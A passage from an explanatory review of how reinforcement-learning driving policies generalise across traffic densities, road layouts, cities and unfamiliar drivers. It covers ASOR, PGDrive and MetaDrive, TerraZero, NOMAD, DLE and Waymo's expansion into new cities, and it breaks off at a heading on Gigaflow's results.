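### Results in MetaDrive and elsewhere

For the driving experiment, Xue and colleagues trained policies in MetaDrive with varying traffic density. They compared ESCP plus ASOR with six other methods:

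- SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no context encoder.
- OSI uses an encoder to identify the parameters of the environment.
- CaDM and ESCP train their encoders with additional tasks, such as predicting the next state.
- SRPO changes the reward much as ASOR does, but assumes that the same states are accessible in every context.
- GARAT imitates an expert's states and ignores the reward.

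ESCP with ASOR performed best. The comparison with ESCP alone is the most informative because the two differ only in the added reward. The paper presents the results as curves, without a table of final scores or a list of densities. The curves support the claim that ASOR helps a policy learn from mixed densities. They don't show that the policy is safer, since a higher reward can come with more crashes, as it did in the FUSION and CARLA tests. They also don't measure transfer to a new density. Xue and colleagues describe their problem as efficient training in several source domains, and suggest combining ASOR with other methods for transfer.

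The experiments with simulated robots show more clearly what ASOR adds. The training data combined recordings from three sets of dynamics, including one with three times the usual body mass. Over 12 datasets, a method called MAPLE averaged a score of 0.36, which rose to 0.40 with SRPO and 0.45 with ASOR. Ignoring visit frequency when selecting states lowered ASOR's score to 0.39, and ignoring state value lowered it to 0.40. Selecting states at random gave 0.34, which is worse than MAPLE alone.

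In separate online tests, ASOR helped least with a robot that can't fall over. Xue and colleagues say this is because changed dynamics have little effect on which states this robot can reach. For a walking robot, the added reward dropped sharply just before a fall, while the original reward hardly changed. A similar drop before a collision would be a useful early warning, if the discriminator learned to produce it.

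ASOR was also useful in an obstacle-race game with ten maps. Jumping helps on maps with different heights but wastes time on flat ones. Adding ASOR to PPO reduced the rate of unnecessary jumps from 6.4% to 2.9% and raised the success rate from 36.1% to 38.7%.

### When a context encoder helps

A context encoder is most useful when the best action depends on traffic density and the agent can infer that density from recent experience, as in the counting example. It adds less when a single observation already shows how crowded the road is.

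The way an encoder learns also matters. Röder, Benad and colleagues test one approach in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025). Their encoder reads a window of recent observations and actions and produces a code z. A second network then predicts the next observation from the current one, the action and z. Training reduces the prediction error

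‖o_{t+1} − f(o_t, a_t, z_t)‖²

so z should contain whatever the current observation lacks for predicting what comes next. In traffic, such a code could capture how abruptly cars cut in as well as how often, provided that both varied during training.

Separating these causes may be harder. In one of the tasks, a robot swings a ball on a string into a cup, with different gravity and string lengths. When Röder and colleagues changed the most influential number in the code, the predicted ball moved as if the string were shorter and gravity stronger, so that one number had combined two causes. A code for traffic could similarly combine density and aggressive driving, which call for different responses if density means smaller gaps and aggression means that drivers won't yield.

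Röder and colleagues also prove that a short window can contain nearly all the information about the context. The proof assumes that observations far apart in time are almost independent, and they acknowledge that slow-changing environments may violate this assumption. A queue of cars that barely moves for several minutes would be such an environment.

### Context-aware world models

Röder and colleagues built their encoder into DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model (a network that predicts the results of actions) and trains the policy on experience simulated by that model. In *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024), Prasanna, Farid and colleagues had already given DreamerV3 the true context. If the context is only part of the observation, the model has to retain it while predicting future steps. Their method instead supplies the context at every simulated step, so it can also start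 from a recorded situation and simulate what would happen in another context. A driving policy could be trained this way on a recorded merge with denser traffic.

The main difficulty comes when the context is outside the training range. On the ball task, all of Röder and colleagues' methods scored between 0.92 and 0.95 within the range, including one with no context input. Outside it, when the policies received positions and speeds instead of images, the policy using the inferred code scored 0.37, the two given the true context scored 0.23 and 0.28, and the one without context scored about 0.20. Röder and colleagues suggest that the policies given the true context had overfitted to the training values. An inferred code isn't always better, since on a walking task with images, the true context gave the best result outside the range, 0.78 against 0.76.

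*Context-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing* (Moustafa and Dusparic, 2025) studies a setting closer to traffic, a simulated race against other cars. Two numbers, the context, set the other cars' speed and steering. Both stayed between −0.15 and 0.15 in training and ranged from −0.3 to 0.3 in the tests, which used 50 laps for each combination of values and five training runs for each method. The policy received the true context and didn't have to infer it.

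One of the methods, cMask, multiplies the context by a learned mask between 0 and 1, so it can ignore the other cars' driving style when that doesn't matter, such as when no other car is nearby. The table shows how many of the 50 laps ended in a collision with another car, first for contexts inside the training range and then for contexts outside it.

| Track and opponents | No context | True context | Masked context |
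|---|---|---|---|
| ESP, one | 17.1 → 18.6 | 9.4 → 14.7 | 26.6 → 23.4 |
| ESP, three | 18.5 → 19.3 | 20.3 → 20.4 | 14.7 → 18.4 |
| GBR, one | 10.1 → 14.3 | 10.6 → 12.4 | 9.6 → 13.3 |
| GBR, three | 15.0 → 19.1 | 3.7 → 10.5 | 12.8 → 14.9 |

A method with context had the fewest collisions in every row, but it was not always the same method. The masked version was the worst on ESP with one opponent. Collisions increased outside the training range in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The counts are hard to interpret because the policies completed only 42% to 64% of a lap on average, and a car that hits the wall early has less time to hit an opponent. Moustafa and Dusparic recognise that a fixed, observable context limits how far their results apply to real vehicles.

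ASOR has a similar limit, since "globally accessible" refers only to the training contexts. A gap that exists at 10, 20 and 30 vehicles per kilometre may not exist at 60. At that density, the encoder may also produce a code that the policy has never received or that it associates with lighter traffic.

One way to widen the range is to imagine contexts that the simulator never provided. Li and colleagues do this for the ego vehicle, which their world model treats separately, so they can change its parameters and generate new imagined drives. The policy receives the ratio of the new parameters to the original ones as its context. This works because a short set of physical equations describes how the car moves. There are no equally reliable equations for how other drivers react to crowding, so a world model trained in light traffic would have to extrapolate their reactions.

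## Training on many road layouts and testing on unseen ones

New road layouts are easier to generate than new driver reactions to crowding, because a simulator can build roads from simple geometric rules. *Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (2020) introduced PGDrive, a simulator that does this automatically, so researchers can train a policy on one set of maps and test it on different ones.

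### The same acceleration at different junctions

Suppose the ego vehicle and a second car are each 20 metres from the point where their lanes cross. The ego vehicle is travelling at 7 metres per second and the second car at 10 metres per second. If the ego vehicle holds its speed, it reaches the crossing point after 2.9 seconds, when the second car has already passed. If it accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, both cars arrive after 2 seconds and collide, unless the other driver brakes.

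The same acceleration would be harmless in parallel lanes that never meet. At a motorway ramp, it brings the two cars level just as the second one has to merge, and that driver can't wait beyond the end of the acceleration lane. At a roundabout that the ego vehicle is about to enter, the second car may exit before the meeting point. If 40% of cars do so, the acceleration leads to a conflict in the other 60% of cases.

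In the earlier notation, the road m changes p(o'|o,e,m,ψ), the probabilities of the other vehicles' next states. A policy in PGDrive receives 240 lidar distances with a range of 50 metres, its own speed and steering, its distance to the road edges, points along its route, and the positions and headings of the four nearest vehicles. None of these inputs shows which lanes the other vehicles will follow. Two layouts can therefore produce similar inputs but lead to different next states, so a new layout is a dynamics shift for that policy.

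### How the generator builds a map

Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *MetaDrive*, describe the map-building algorithm, which both simulators use. It assembles maps from seven types of block: straight road, curve, ramp, fork, roundabout, T-junction and four-way intersection. Each type has its own adjustable parameters, such as the curvature or the number of lanes, and each block has "sockets", short pieces of straight road where another block can attach. The algorithm works as follows:

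1. It picks a block type at random, with equal probability for each type, and draws the block's parameters.
2. It picks one socket on the new block and one on the existing map, and rotates the new block so that the two fit together.
3. If the new block would cross a road already on the map, it discards the block and tries another, up to a fixed number of attempts.
4. If every attempt fails, it removes the previous block and continues from there.
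5. It stops when the map has the required number of blocks.

A random seed determines the whole scene, so researchers can keep training and test scenes separate by using different seeds. In PGDrive's documentation, seeds 0 to 199 generate a fixed test set of 200 maps, and the training maps start at seed 1000.

In this split, the training and test maps are different but use the same types of block. A test map may contain a roundabout of a new size directly after a ramp, but the policy has probably driven through other roundabouts and ramps in training. This is the mildest form of zero-shot transfer that Kirk and colleagues describe. A harder test would leave all roundabouts out of training.

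### From one training map to a thousand

The main PGDrive experiment used seven training sets, ranging from one map to 1,000. For each set, the researchers trained policies with PPO and SAC, running everything five times. They then tested all policies on the same maps and measured the success rate, the share of episodes in which the car reached its destination.

In the PGDrive paper's experiments, PPO and SAC agents trained on a single map did well on that map and much worse on the test maps. As the number of training maps grew, test success kept rising and training success fell, until the two roughly matched. SAC did better than PPO on unseen maps. The paper plots these success rates as curves and doesn't list the values.

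A gap between scores on training maps and unseen maps is better evidence of overfitting than a gap between light and heavy traffic, because the same generator produced both sets of maps and neither should be harder on average. A policy that scores much higher on its training maps must be using details specific to them. For instance, it may have learned to accelerate at a point where no car ever emerged from the side during training. If there is only one training map, the gap could also be partly due to that map being unusually easy.

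The rise in test success is more informative than the closing of the gap between training and test scores. SAC trained for one million steps, so with 1,000 maps it had an average of 1,000 steps per map, fewer than the 1,500 that MetaDrive allows for a single episode. A policy trained so briefly on each map has little chance to memorise any of them, so its training and test scores should be similar whether it drives well or badly.

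IntersectionZoo is a benchmark based on intersections in real cities. Policies using the standard algorithms PPO and DDPG were trained and tested on the same intersections, 282 in Salt Lake City and 621 in Atlanta. At many of these intersections, the policies caused higher emissions or let fewer vehicles through than human driving. The results were worse in Atlanta, even though the policies there had more intersections to train on.

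The number of maps needed also depends on the task. In OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, agents trained to navigate 20,000 randomly generated mazes still did considerably worse on new ones.

The PGDrive experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of road layout. Each seed fixes the whole scene, so a larger training set has more arrangements of traffic as well as more roads. A policy trained on one scene may have memorised when particular cars appear. To separate the effects of layout and traffic, a researcher could train one policy on a single map with new traffic in every episode, and another on many maps with as little variation in traffic as possible.

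### Blocks in combination

Another PGDrive experiment held the total number of blocks constant. One policy trained on 100 maps of three blocks each, and another on 300 maps of one block each. Both learned to solve their training maps, but the policy trained on three-block maps did better on new three-block maps.

Training on each kind of junction was therefore not enough. One likely reason is that a car on a one-block map never arrives from another block. On a longer map, it may leave a curve at speed and reach an intersection with less time to react to crossing traffic than it ever had in training. Cars start each block in different states than they did in training, even though the block types are the same.

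### Density and friction in PGDrive

The PGDrive paper also tests traffic density separately. One policy was trained at a density of 0.1, on the simulator's own scale, and another at densities that varied between 0 and 0.4. The second performed better at every density tested, including 0.5 and 0.6, which neither policy was trained on.

The second policy's better results may be due to heavier training traffic as well as more varied traffic. If its training densities were spread evenly over their range, as the label "Uniform" suggests, they averaged 0.2, twice the first policy's fixed density. The highest test density was six times the first policy's training density but only 1.5 times the top of the second policy's range. Training a third policy at a fixed density of 0.2 or 0.4 would show how much of the improvement comes from heavier traffic alone.

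Harder training conditions may improve generalisation even when they are not more varied. Policies trained with a fixed tyre friction coefficient of 0.6 generalised better than policies trained with a fixed coefficient of 1.0. This comparison is only suggestive, because lower friction changes the ego vehicle's dynamics and not the traffic.

### Safety limits on unseen maps

Overfitting can also make a policy drive less safely on new maps than on its training maps. In further scenes with traffic cones and broken-down vehicles on the road, each crash added 1 to the episode's cost instead of ending the episode. PPO policies trained on few maps had low costs in training and high costs on the test maps. Using a Lagrangian penalty instead of a fixed penalty for crashes cut the test cost by about half. Both versions improved with more training maps.

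Li, Peng and colleagues give numerical results for a similar experiment in MetaDrive, with a cost limit of 1. The table shows performance on the test maps.

| Method | Average cost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, fixed crash penalty | 3.38 | 80% |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 1.90 | 71% |
| PPO, fixed crash penalty | 3.33 | 21% |
| PPO, Lagrangian | 1.82 | 48% |

SAC with the Lagrangian penalty stayed within the cost limit during training but had nearly twice the permitted cost on the test maps. New roads and obstacles were enough to break the limit here, whereas heavier traffic broke it in the invented example of fast and slow driving.

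### Generated maps and recorded roads

MetaDrive can also import recorded scenes from Waymo's driving data. Li, Peng and colleagues trained policies on up to 1,000 of these scenes and tested them on 100 others, and again found that more training scenes improved the test results. With more than 100 training scenes, the policies did slightly better on the test scenes than on the training scenes. The researchers attribute this to the training scenes, which came from raw data that included invalid cases, whereas people had carefully selected the test scenes. The gap between training and test results therefore measures overfitting only if the two sets are equally difficult.

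They then used the Waymo scenes to test the PPO policies trained on generated maps. Training on more generated maps had clearly helped on other generated maps, but it did not improve success on the Waymo scenes. The small gap at 1,000 maps therefore did not predict performance on recorded roads.

In a third experiment, the researchers kept the total at 100 training scenes but raised the share of Waymo scenes from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, test success on Waymo scenes rose and training success fell. The researchers conclude that real scenes are harder, but the invalid scenes that they blame in their first experiment could also have lowered training success.

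The generated and recorded scenes differed in how other cars behaved as well as in road layout. On the generated maps, the other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model and reacted to the ego vehicle, while on the Waymo maps they replayed their recorded paths regardless of what it did. A policy that had learned to rely on the car behind slowing down would fail on the Waymo maps even if the road layout were familiar. MetaDrive can put reactive cars on the Waymo maps, so a researcher could repeat the test with the same kind of traffic on both sets of roads.

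All of these tests also ran in a simulator, and the generated scenes had no pedestrians or cyclists. The tests can show that a policy depends too much on its training maps, but a policy that passes them may still fail on a real road.

### TerraZero's generated scenes

TerraZero, the 2026 system discussed earlier, generates scenes on existing maps instead of building new roads. Wu and colleagues took the maps from about 487,000 Waymo training scenarios, about 262,000 nuPlan scenarios in four cities, and five synthetic towns from CARLA.

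For each episode, the generator places vehicles at random on the lanes and discards any placement that starts with a collision or breaks a traffic rule. It then follows the lane connections forward from each vehicle to choose a destination. It can close a lane with traffic cones, put a cluster of crashed cars in the road, park vehicles along the kerb or have pedestrians cross the road away from crossings.

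Some of these changes affect who can enter the ego vehicle's path even though the map stays the same. A closed lane forces its traffic to merge. The generator may also remove the protected phase for a left turn, so drivers have to find a gap in oncoming traffic. In the default training set-up, each stop line has an independent traffic-light cycle, so cars on crossing roads can have a green light at the same time.

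The policy learns through self-play, with copies of it controlling other vehicles. Training uses PPO and no recorded human driving. Scripted cars and pedestrians share the road with the copies, partly to keep them from learning habits that work only with one another. In each episode, the destination is hidden from 30% of the vehicles the policy controls, which teaches it to follow the road instead of just heading for a target.

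The network is small, with about 3.5 million parameters. On a machine with eight GPUs, the simulator processes 2.8 million agent-steps per second, counting each controlled vehicle separately. At that rate, the ten million steps of PPO training in the PGDrive experiment would take under four seconds.

### Held-out tests of TerraZero

TerraZero scored 94.19 out of 100 on val14, a standard set of nuPlan scenes with reactive traffic. The best earlier self-play policy, Gigaflow, scored 93.8, and PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, scored 92.13. However, TerraZero had trained on nuPlan maps, and Wu and colleagues describe val14 as a test of ordinary driving within the training distribution, so it measures driving quality more than transfer to new layouts.

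Their comparison of five policies is a better test of transfer. The policies trained on different sources of maps: Waymo, all of nuPlan, two subsets of nuPlan's cities, and the CARLA towns. Each then drove on Waymo maps and in nuPlan's four cities without further training. One score measured how closely the simulated traffic resembled recorded human driving, and another measured the ego vehicle's safety.

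The policy trained on only five synthetic towns averaged 0.720 for realism and 0.722 for safety, compared with the best averages of 0.731 and 0.740. Scores varied much more with the test location than with the source of the training maps.

Each policy was tested on only about 100 scenarios per test location. If each scenario were scored as a pass or a fail, the standard error of a policy's average safety score over the five locations would be about 0.02, so the difference of 0.018 could be due to chance. The tests could also have missed a real disadvantage of a few hundredths.

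Wu and colleagues also compared two policies trained to control all the road users in a scene, one on nuPlan maps and the other on Waymo maps. On Waymo scenes, the nuPlan policy scored 0.733 for the realism of its vehicles and had a collision rate of 0.7%, while the Waymo policy scored 0.740 and had a collision rate of 0.6%. The nuPlan policy had trained for only a third as many epochs, so its slightly worse results may not be due to the maps.

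Wu and colleagues conclude that transfer depends on how training randomises the scenes, not on the amount of map data. The claim about randomisation has less support, because all five policies in the transfer study trained with it. A policy trained on the same five towns with fixed traffic and vehicle dynamics would show what randomisation adds.

### Why five towns might be enough

In the MetaDrive experiments, training on more synthetic maps didn't improve driving on Waymo roads. In TerraZero, however, training on five synthetic towns worked nearly as well as training on hundreds of thousands of recorded scenes. One reason may be that a CARLA town provides more variety than a PGDrive map. A generated PGDrive map can consist of three blocks, with one arrangement of traffic for each seed. A CARLA town is a whole road network, and TerraZero fills it with new vehicles, destinations and obstacles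 in every episode.

The policies also receive different information. TerraZero's policy observes up to 200 nearby road segments and 20 other road users, so it can often infer where another car's lane leads. With this information in the state, a new layout is more like an unfamiliar starting state than a change in dynamics. MetaDrive's policy has to estimate the layout from lidar distances and its own route. The much longer training and more varied traffic could also each explain part of the improvement.

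The scores also measure different things. A MetaDrive policy succeeds only if it reaches its destination. TerraZero's safety score in the transfer study is the lowest of four component scores, for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, driving in the right direction and keeping a sufficient time to collision. Progress does not count toward this score, so a hesitant policy could do well. The other cars in that test replayed recorded paths, as they did in MetaDrive's Waymo tests, so neither result shows how traffic on an unfamiliar road would respond to the policy.

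## Moving a driving policy from Boston to Singapore

TerraZero's policies drove in new cities without further training. A developer who knows the next city in advance can instead train for it, and maps are easier to obtain than recordings of local drivers. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) presents NOMAD, a method that adapts a policy from Boston to Singapore using a map and some coarse traffic information.

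### What changes between the cities

A car turning right in Boston joins the nearest lane of the side road, but in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, it has to cross the oncoming lane and is more likely to meet another car. Lanes in Singapore are often narrower, and its junctions have different shapes. Drivers may also follow more closely or yield less often.

In the earlier notation, the move changes both the road m and the drivers' habits ψ in p(o'|o,e,m,ψ). A map of Singapore provides the new m but not the new ψ. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that the map determines much of how the best driving behaviour differs between cities. If so, a developer could do much of the adaptation without observing local drivers.

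### The Boston policy in Singapore

Wang and colleagues randomly chose 4,000 nine-second scenarios from nuPlan's recordings of each city, 3,200 for training and 800 for testing. They trained the starting policy by behaviour cloning on the Boston recordings.

The policy receives the ego vehicle's state and goal, and information about up to 63 other vehicles and 200 pieces of road within 100 metres. Ten times a second, it chooses a small change in position and heading. It has no memory, so it can't learn about local drivers during a drive.

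A car succeeds if it comes within 2 metres of its goal before the nine seconds are up. The Boston policy succeeded in 56% of cases in Boston and, without further training, in 42% in Singapore. A policy cloned from Singapore recordings succeeded in 55% of cases in Singapore. The move therefore lowered the success rate by about 13 percentage points, and most of the failures in Singapore would have occurred without it.

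In Singapore, the policy failed by leaving the road in 36.0% of cases, by running out of time in 20.5%, and by colliding in only 3.9%. The off-road failures are not strictly a dynamics shift, because the policy observes the road edges, and in both cities the simulator moves the car exactly as the chosen action specifies.

### How NOMAD adapts the policy

NOMAD builds its own training scenes on the Singapore map, as follows:

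1. It takes a segment of the map and finds the lanes and the connections between them.
2. It draws a traffic density at random from a distribution for the whole city, and multiplies it by the length of the lanes to get the number of moving vehicles. It sometimes adds parked ones.
3. It places the vehicles on the lanes with safe gaps between them. Their starting speeds average 85% of the speed limit for that segment.
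4. It gives each moving vehicle a goal by following the lane connections forward, typically for about nine seconds' travel at the starting speed.
5. The current policy drives all the moving vehicles in self-play, and PPO updates it.

The 3,200 training maps have eight scenes each, for a total of 25,600. Training ran for a billion interaction steps, which took 72 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

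The reward at each step is

r = 1.0·[goal reached] − 0.75·[collision] − 0.75·[off the road]

Colliding or leaving the road doesn't end the episode. A car that reaches its goal earns 0.25 before discounting if it spent one step off the road, and −0.5 if it spent two. The reward has no term for comfort, traffic lights or the correct side of the road. The policy has to learn to keep left because its goals lie in left-hand lanes and oncoming cars start in the other lanes.

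With so simple a reward, a policy could learn to reach its goals by driving in ways that no person would. NOMAD therefore penalises departures from the Boston policy π⁰. It chooses the adapted policy π_θ to

maximise J_PPO(θ) − λ·E[(1/H)·Σ_t D_KL(π⁰(·|o_t) ‖ π_θ(·|o_t))]

J_PPO is the usual PPO objective, which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits the size of each update. H is the 90 steps of an episode, o_t is the observation at step t, and λ is 0.08. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ:

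D_KL(π⁰ ‖ π_θ) = Σ_a π⁰(a|o)·log[π⁰(a|o)/π_θ(a|o)]

Suppose the Boston policy moves right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1 in some situation. An adapted policy that reverses these probabilities has a divergence of 1.76. If it moves right with probability 0.01 instead, the divergence is 3.82, and the divergence grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The adapted policy can therefore prefer a different action, but it is heavily penalized for completely giving up an action that is common in Boston. With a larger λ, the policy drives more like a person but reaches fewer goals.

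### Results in Singapore

Wang and colleagues measured realism as well as success. Their realism score compares the simulated driving with recordings of people in the same scenes on nine features, including speed, acceleration, and distance to other vehicles and the road edge. The score is higher when the recorded behaviour is more probable under the policy, and collisions and road departures count double. The researchers used the Singapore recordings only to calculate this score, not to train the policy.

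| Policy | Success rate | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 19.5% | 0.615 |
| Cloned from Boston drivers | 42.3% | 0.679 |
| Cloned from Singapore drivers | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87.3% to 94.3% | 0.757 to 0.770 |
| Recorded human actions, rounded | 88.3% | 0.806 |

The NOMAD row covers the versions of the policy saved during training that no other version beat on both success rate and realism. A typical one has a success rate above 90% and a realism score of about 0.765. Choosing a version with a success rate 7 percentage points higher lowers the realism score by only about 0.012. The selected versions had about the same success rates on another 800 Singapore scenarios.

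NOMAD has a higher success rate than the recorded human actions, but this doesn't mean it drives better than humans. The simulator rounds each human action to the nearest one available to the policy, and the rounding errors add up over nine seconds. Without rounding, the human drivers always reach their goals, because each goal is a place the driver reached.

Most of NOMAD's improvement came from keeping the car on the road. Failures from leaving the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9% of cases, failures from running out of time alone fell from 20.5% to 6.5%, and failures involving a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. These figures leave out cars that hit something but still reached their goals, which count as successes.

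The realism score improved for the same reason. Its map-related component rose from about 0.55 to above 0.87 during training, while the component for interactions with other vehicles hardly changed. The component for speed, acceleration and turning fell from about 0.51 to 0.42, so the higher total doesn't mean the policy had learned Singapore's driving style.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

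To find out what the Boston policy contributes, Wang and colleagues trained a policy from scratch on the Singapore map, with no penalty for departing from human driving. It reached 99% success, but its realism levelled off between about 0.65 and 0.70. The Boston policy therefore contributed human-like driving, which wasn't needed to reach the goals.

Another version started from the Boston policy but did its self-play in Boston. In Singapore, it did better than the original Boston policy but much worse than NOMAD. This is the most direct evidence that the map matters, since extra practice in Boston wasn't enough to match NOMAD.

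A third version had access to the 3,200 recordings from Singapore. It was trained by behaviour cloning on local drivers and then by self-play in both recorded and generated scenes. It was only slightly better than NOMAD. The paper plots this comparison and the one with Boston self-play as curves but does not list the scores.

NOMAD also worked for other pairs of cities with the same reward and settings. For Singapore to Boston, it raised the success rate from 37% to 72–89%, depending on the saved version. For Singapore to Pittsburgh, the success rate reached 80–86%. Results varied more between training runs in Boston, where the standard deviation was up to 9 percentage points, than in Singapore, where it was less than 2.

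### How much of the difference is in the map?

The side of the road that traffic drives on seems to explain little of the policies' trouble in a new city. Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore scenes so that traffic kept right, and the Boston policy's success rate rose only from 42.3% to 44.0%. Mirroring the Boston scenes raised the Singapore policy's success rate by 1.5 percentage points. NOMAD also helped about as much between Boston and Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps right. However, the cloned policies fail so often even in the cities where they were trained that their other mistakes could hide the benefit of mirroring. The Boston self-play policy would be a better one to test on the mirrored map.

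Self-play in Boston and self-play in Singapore differed in more than the city. The Boston version trained in recorded scenes, while NOMAD trained in generated ones. Running NOMAD's generator on Boston maps would remove this difference. The Singapore scenarios also all come from one district, one-north, so NOMAD's training and test scenes share a road network. That is realistic for an operator with a map of its service area, but some of NOMAD's advantage may come from training on those particular roads rather than from learning what Singapore's roads have in common. Training in half of the district and testing in the other half would help check this.

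The map data lacked speed limits, so Wang and colleagues used the highest starting speed recorded in each map segment. They also fitted the density distribution to recorded traffic. An operator could get both summaries from other sources, and neither shows how anyone drove from one moment to the next.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns other drivers. In the main tests, the policy controlled every moving vehicle, so no Singapore driver took part. Wang and colleagues also ran tests in which the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths. Success fell somewhat compared with the self-play tests, though it stayed far above that of the original Boston policy. This drop doesn't show how the policy would get on with real drivers, who would respond to it. (Policies from different training runs worked well together, but all of them had started from the same Boston policy.)

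Traffic was also very light. Half of the test scenes had three vehicles or fewer at the start, on about 10 kilometres of lane, and typically only half of the vehicles were moving. The fitted distributions give an average of 0.45 vehicles per kilometre of lane in Singapore and 0.81 in Boston, so the policy moved to a city with lighter traffic. A difference in how drivers merge or yield would seldom matter on such empty roads. The results support the claim about the map for following lanes and reaching a nearby goal, but they don't settle whether it holds at busy junctions.

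Moderate errors in the density estimate made almost no difference to the results, but large errors clearly reduced the success rate. The typical distance to the nearest vehicle was 124 metres in the generated scenes and 27 metres in the real test scenes, and a simple classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. NOMAD evidently works even when the training traffic is unrealistic, at least when the test traffic is this sparse.

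Gaps in the maps caused some of the remaining failures. The maps don't mark kerbside parking, so the generator couldn't place parked cars realistically, and the policy was sometimes too hesitant to get past a row of them in time. Cars that started in unmapped car parks behaved erratically.

### Adding local driving data

Recordings of local traffic can supply information about driver behaviour that a map leaves out. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Local-Enhancement Planner for Large-Scale Autonomous Driving*, store this information in the map. Their planner, DLE, has a basic policy that works anywhere. When the car enters a region with stored data, a neural network summarises how vehicles there have behaved and adds the summary to the policy's input. When the car leaves, the planner returns to the basic policy.

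Deng and colleagues let the transition probabilities depend on the car's position on the map. This is close to a contextual MDP with the region as its context, except that the context can change during a drive. Adding the position directly to the state would require a lot of data for every place. DLE instead learns a summary of local behaviour, so two places with similar traffic can have similar summaries. During training, it omits the local information in about half of the episodes, so the policy also learns to drive without it.

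The test used two simulated regions with different road shapes, where another vehicle merges near the ego vehicle. Merging drivers usually stay in their lane in one region and often move in front of the ego vehicle in the other. The table gives each policy's reward as a share of the reward earned by a larger model with a separate expert policy for each region.

| Training | Test region | Share of reward | Collision rate |
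|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 72% |
| Region 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 0% |
| Both, no local information | Both | 0.91 | 6% |
| Both, with local information (DLE) | Both | 0.99 | 0% |

The region 1 policy resembles fast driving in the invented example, since it relies on other drivers staying in lane and crashes where they don't. The region 2 policy resembles slow driving, which is safe in both regions but gives up some reward in region 1. DLE can behave differently in each region with no more parameters than either policy.

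DLE had trained in both regions, so the experiment doesn't test entry into a new one. Each result also comes from 100 tests per region, and even with no collisions in 200 tests, the true collision rate could still be around 1%. But the study does vary driver behavior by region, which NOMAD's tests barely cover. NOMAD could prepare a policy for the new roads, and DLE could then use local recordings to adjust it to the drivers there. DLE assumes that roadside equipment or other vehicles can collect those recordings, so an operator would still need someone to drive there first.

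### How Waymo enters a city

Waymo, a robotaxi company that helps fund Zilin Wang's research, collects local driving data before it starts a service. Its preparations for London closely parallel the Singapore experiment, since the company built its service in the United States, where traffic keeps right, and London traffic keeps left. Waymo (2026) reported in April that it had run tests on a closed course and that trained local drivers had covered tens of thousands of miles on London's roads. This driving gave the company a baseline and let it train its software in a simulated London. The software then began to drive on public roads with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo planned to start a driverless service later that year.

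The account doesn't say whether the software copies the local drivers or how the simulated Londoners behave. It therefore can't settle whether a map alone would have been enough. Local preparation also goes beyond the driving policy. Waymo's chief product officer described months of work with the emergency services, according to Koopman, in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*

Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes the company's standard procedure for new American cities. The company compares the software's performance with an established baseline, looks for local peculiarities and refines the software where necessary. It then validates the changes on real roads and in simulation. Waymo began driverless operation in Miami in November 2025, with public rides planned for the following year. The company says each new city needs fewer local adjustments, but it gives no figures.

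Waymo introduced freeways in stages too. Its cars covered millions of freeway miles with employees and guests before it opened freeway trips to a growing number of public riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025).

These stages didn't prevent later problems with changing road layouts. In May 2026 Waymo suspended freeway rides in all four areas that had them while it improved its software for construction zones and flooded roads (*Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Several of its cars had driven into closed sections of freeway (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). Roadworks can change a freeway's layout overnight, and a policy prepared on the old layout may never have practised on the new one. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million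 Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as one more input alongside the sensors, which lets the onboard computer focus on anything new, such as a detour.

Waymo resumed freeway rides in July. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways after further incidents in construction zones, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported. The restriction dates from 11 November and covers testing as well as passenger service, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Waymo then paused commercial freeway rides in its other markets and went back to testing on freeways with specialists in the car.

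## Self-play policies facing unfamiliar drivers

A policy can also encounter new dynamics on the same road, with the same number of cars, if the other drivers behave differently. This is a particular concern in self-play, because the policy trains mainly with copies of itself.

### Other drivers as part of the dynamics

Let b stand for the actions that all the other drivers take in one time step, and ρ(b|s) for the probability of those actions in state s. Once everyone has acted, the laws of motion T determine what follows. For the ego vehicle, the next state has probability

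p(s'|s,a;ρ) = Σ_b ρ(b|s)·T(s'|s,a,b)

Replacing the drivers changes ρ, and therefore p, while T, the map and the number of cars stay the same. Suppose the ego vehicle and another car are due to reach a crossing point at the same time, and the ego vehicle holds its speed. If the other driver brakes in time in 99% of such cases, the crash risk is 1%. If the other driver does so in only 80% of cases, the same action in the same observed state has a crash risk of 20%.

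In self-play, the policy being trained also controls the other drivers, so the dynamics change as it learns. These drivers act almost at random at first and become competent later. By the end, the policy has adapted to drivers who share its habits, and several sets of habits may work equally well. For example, nobody crashes if cars from the side road always go first, or if cars on the main road always do, but drivers who follow different rules can crash when they meet.

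*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) tested a policy trained on the map of Tartu, Estonia, in 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line, timed to collide if neither changed speed. Two copies of the policy never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters, where a human driver would usually expect to go first. Hiding the stop lines changed which car gave way in only one encounter.

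### Gigaflow's results

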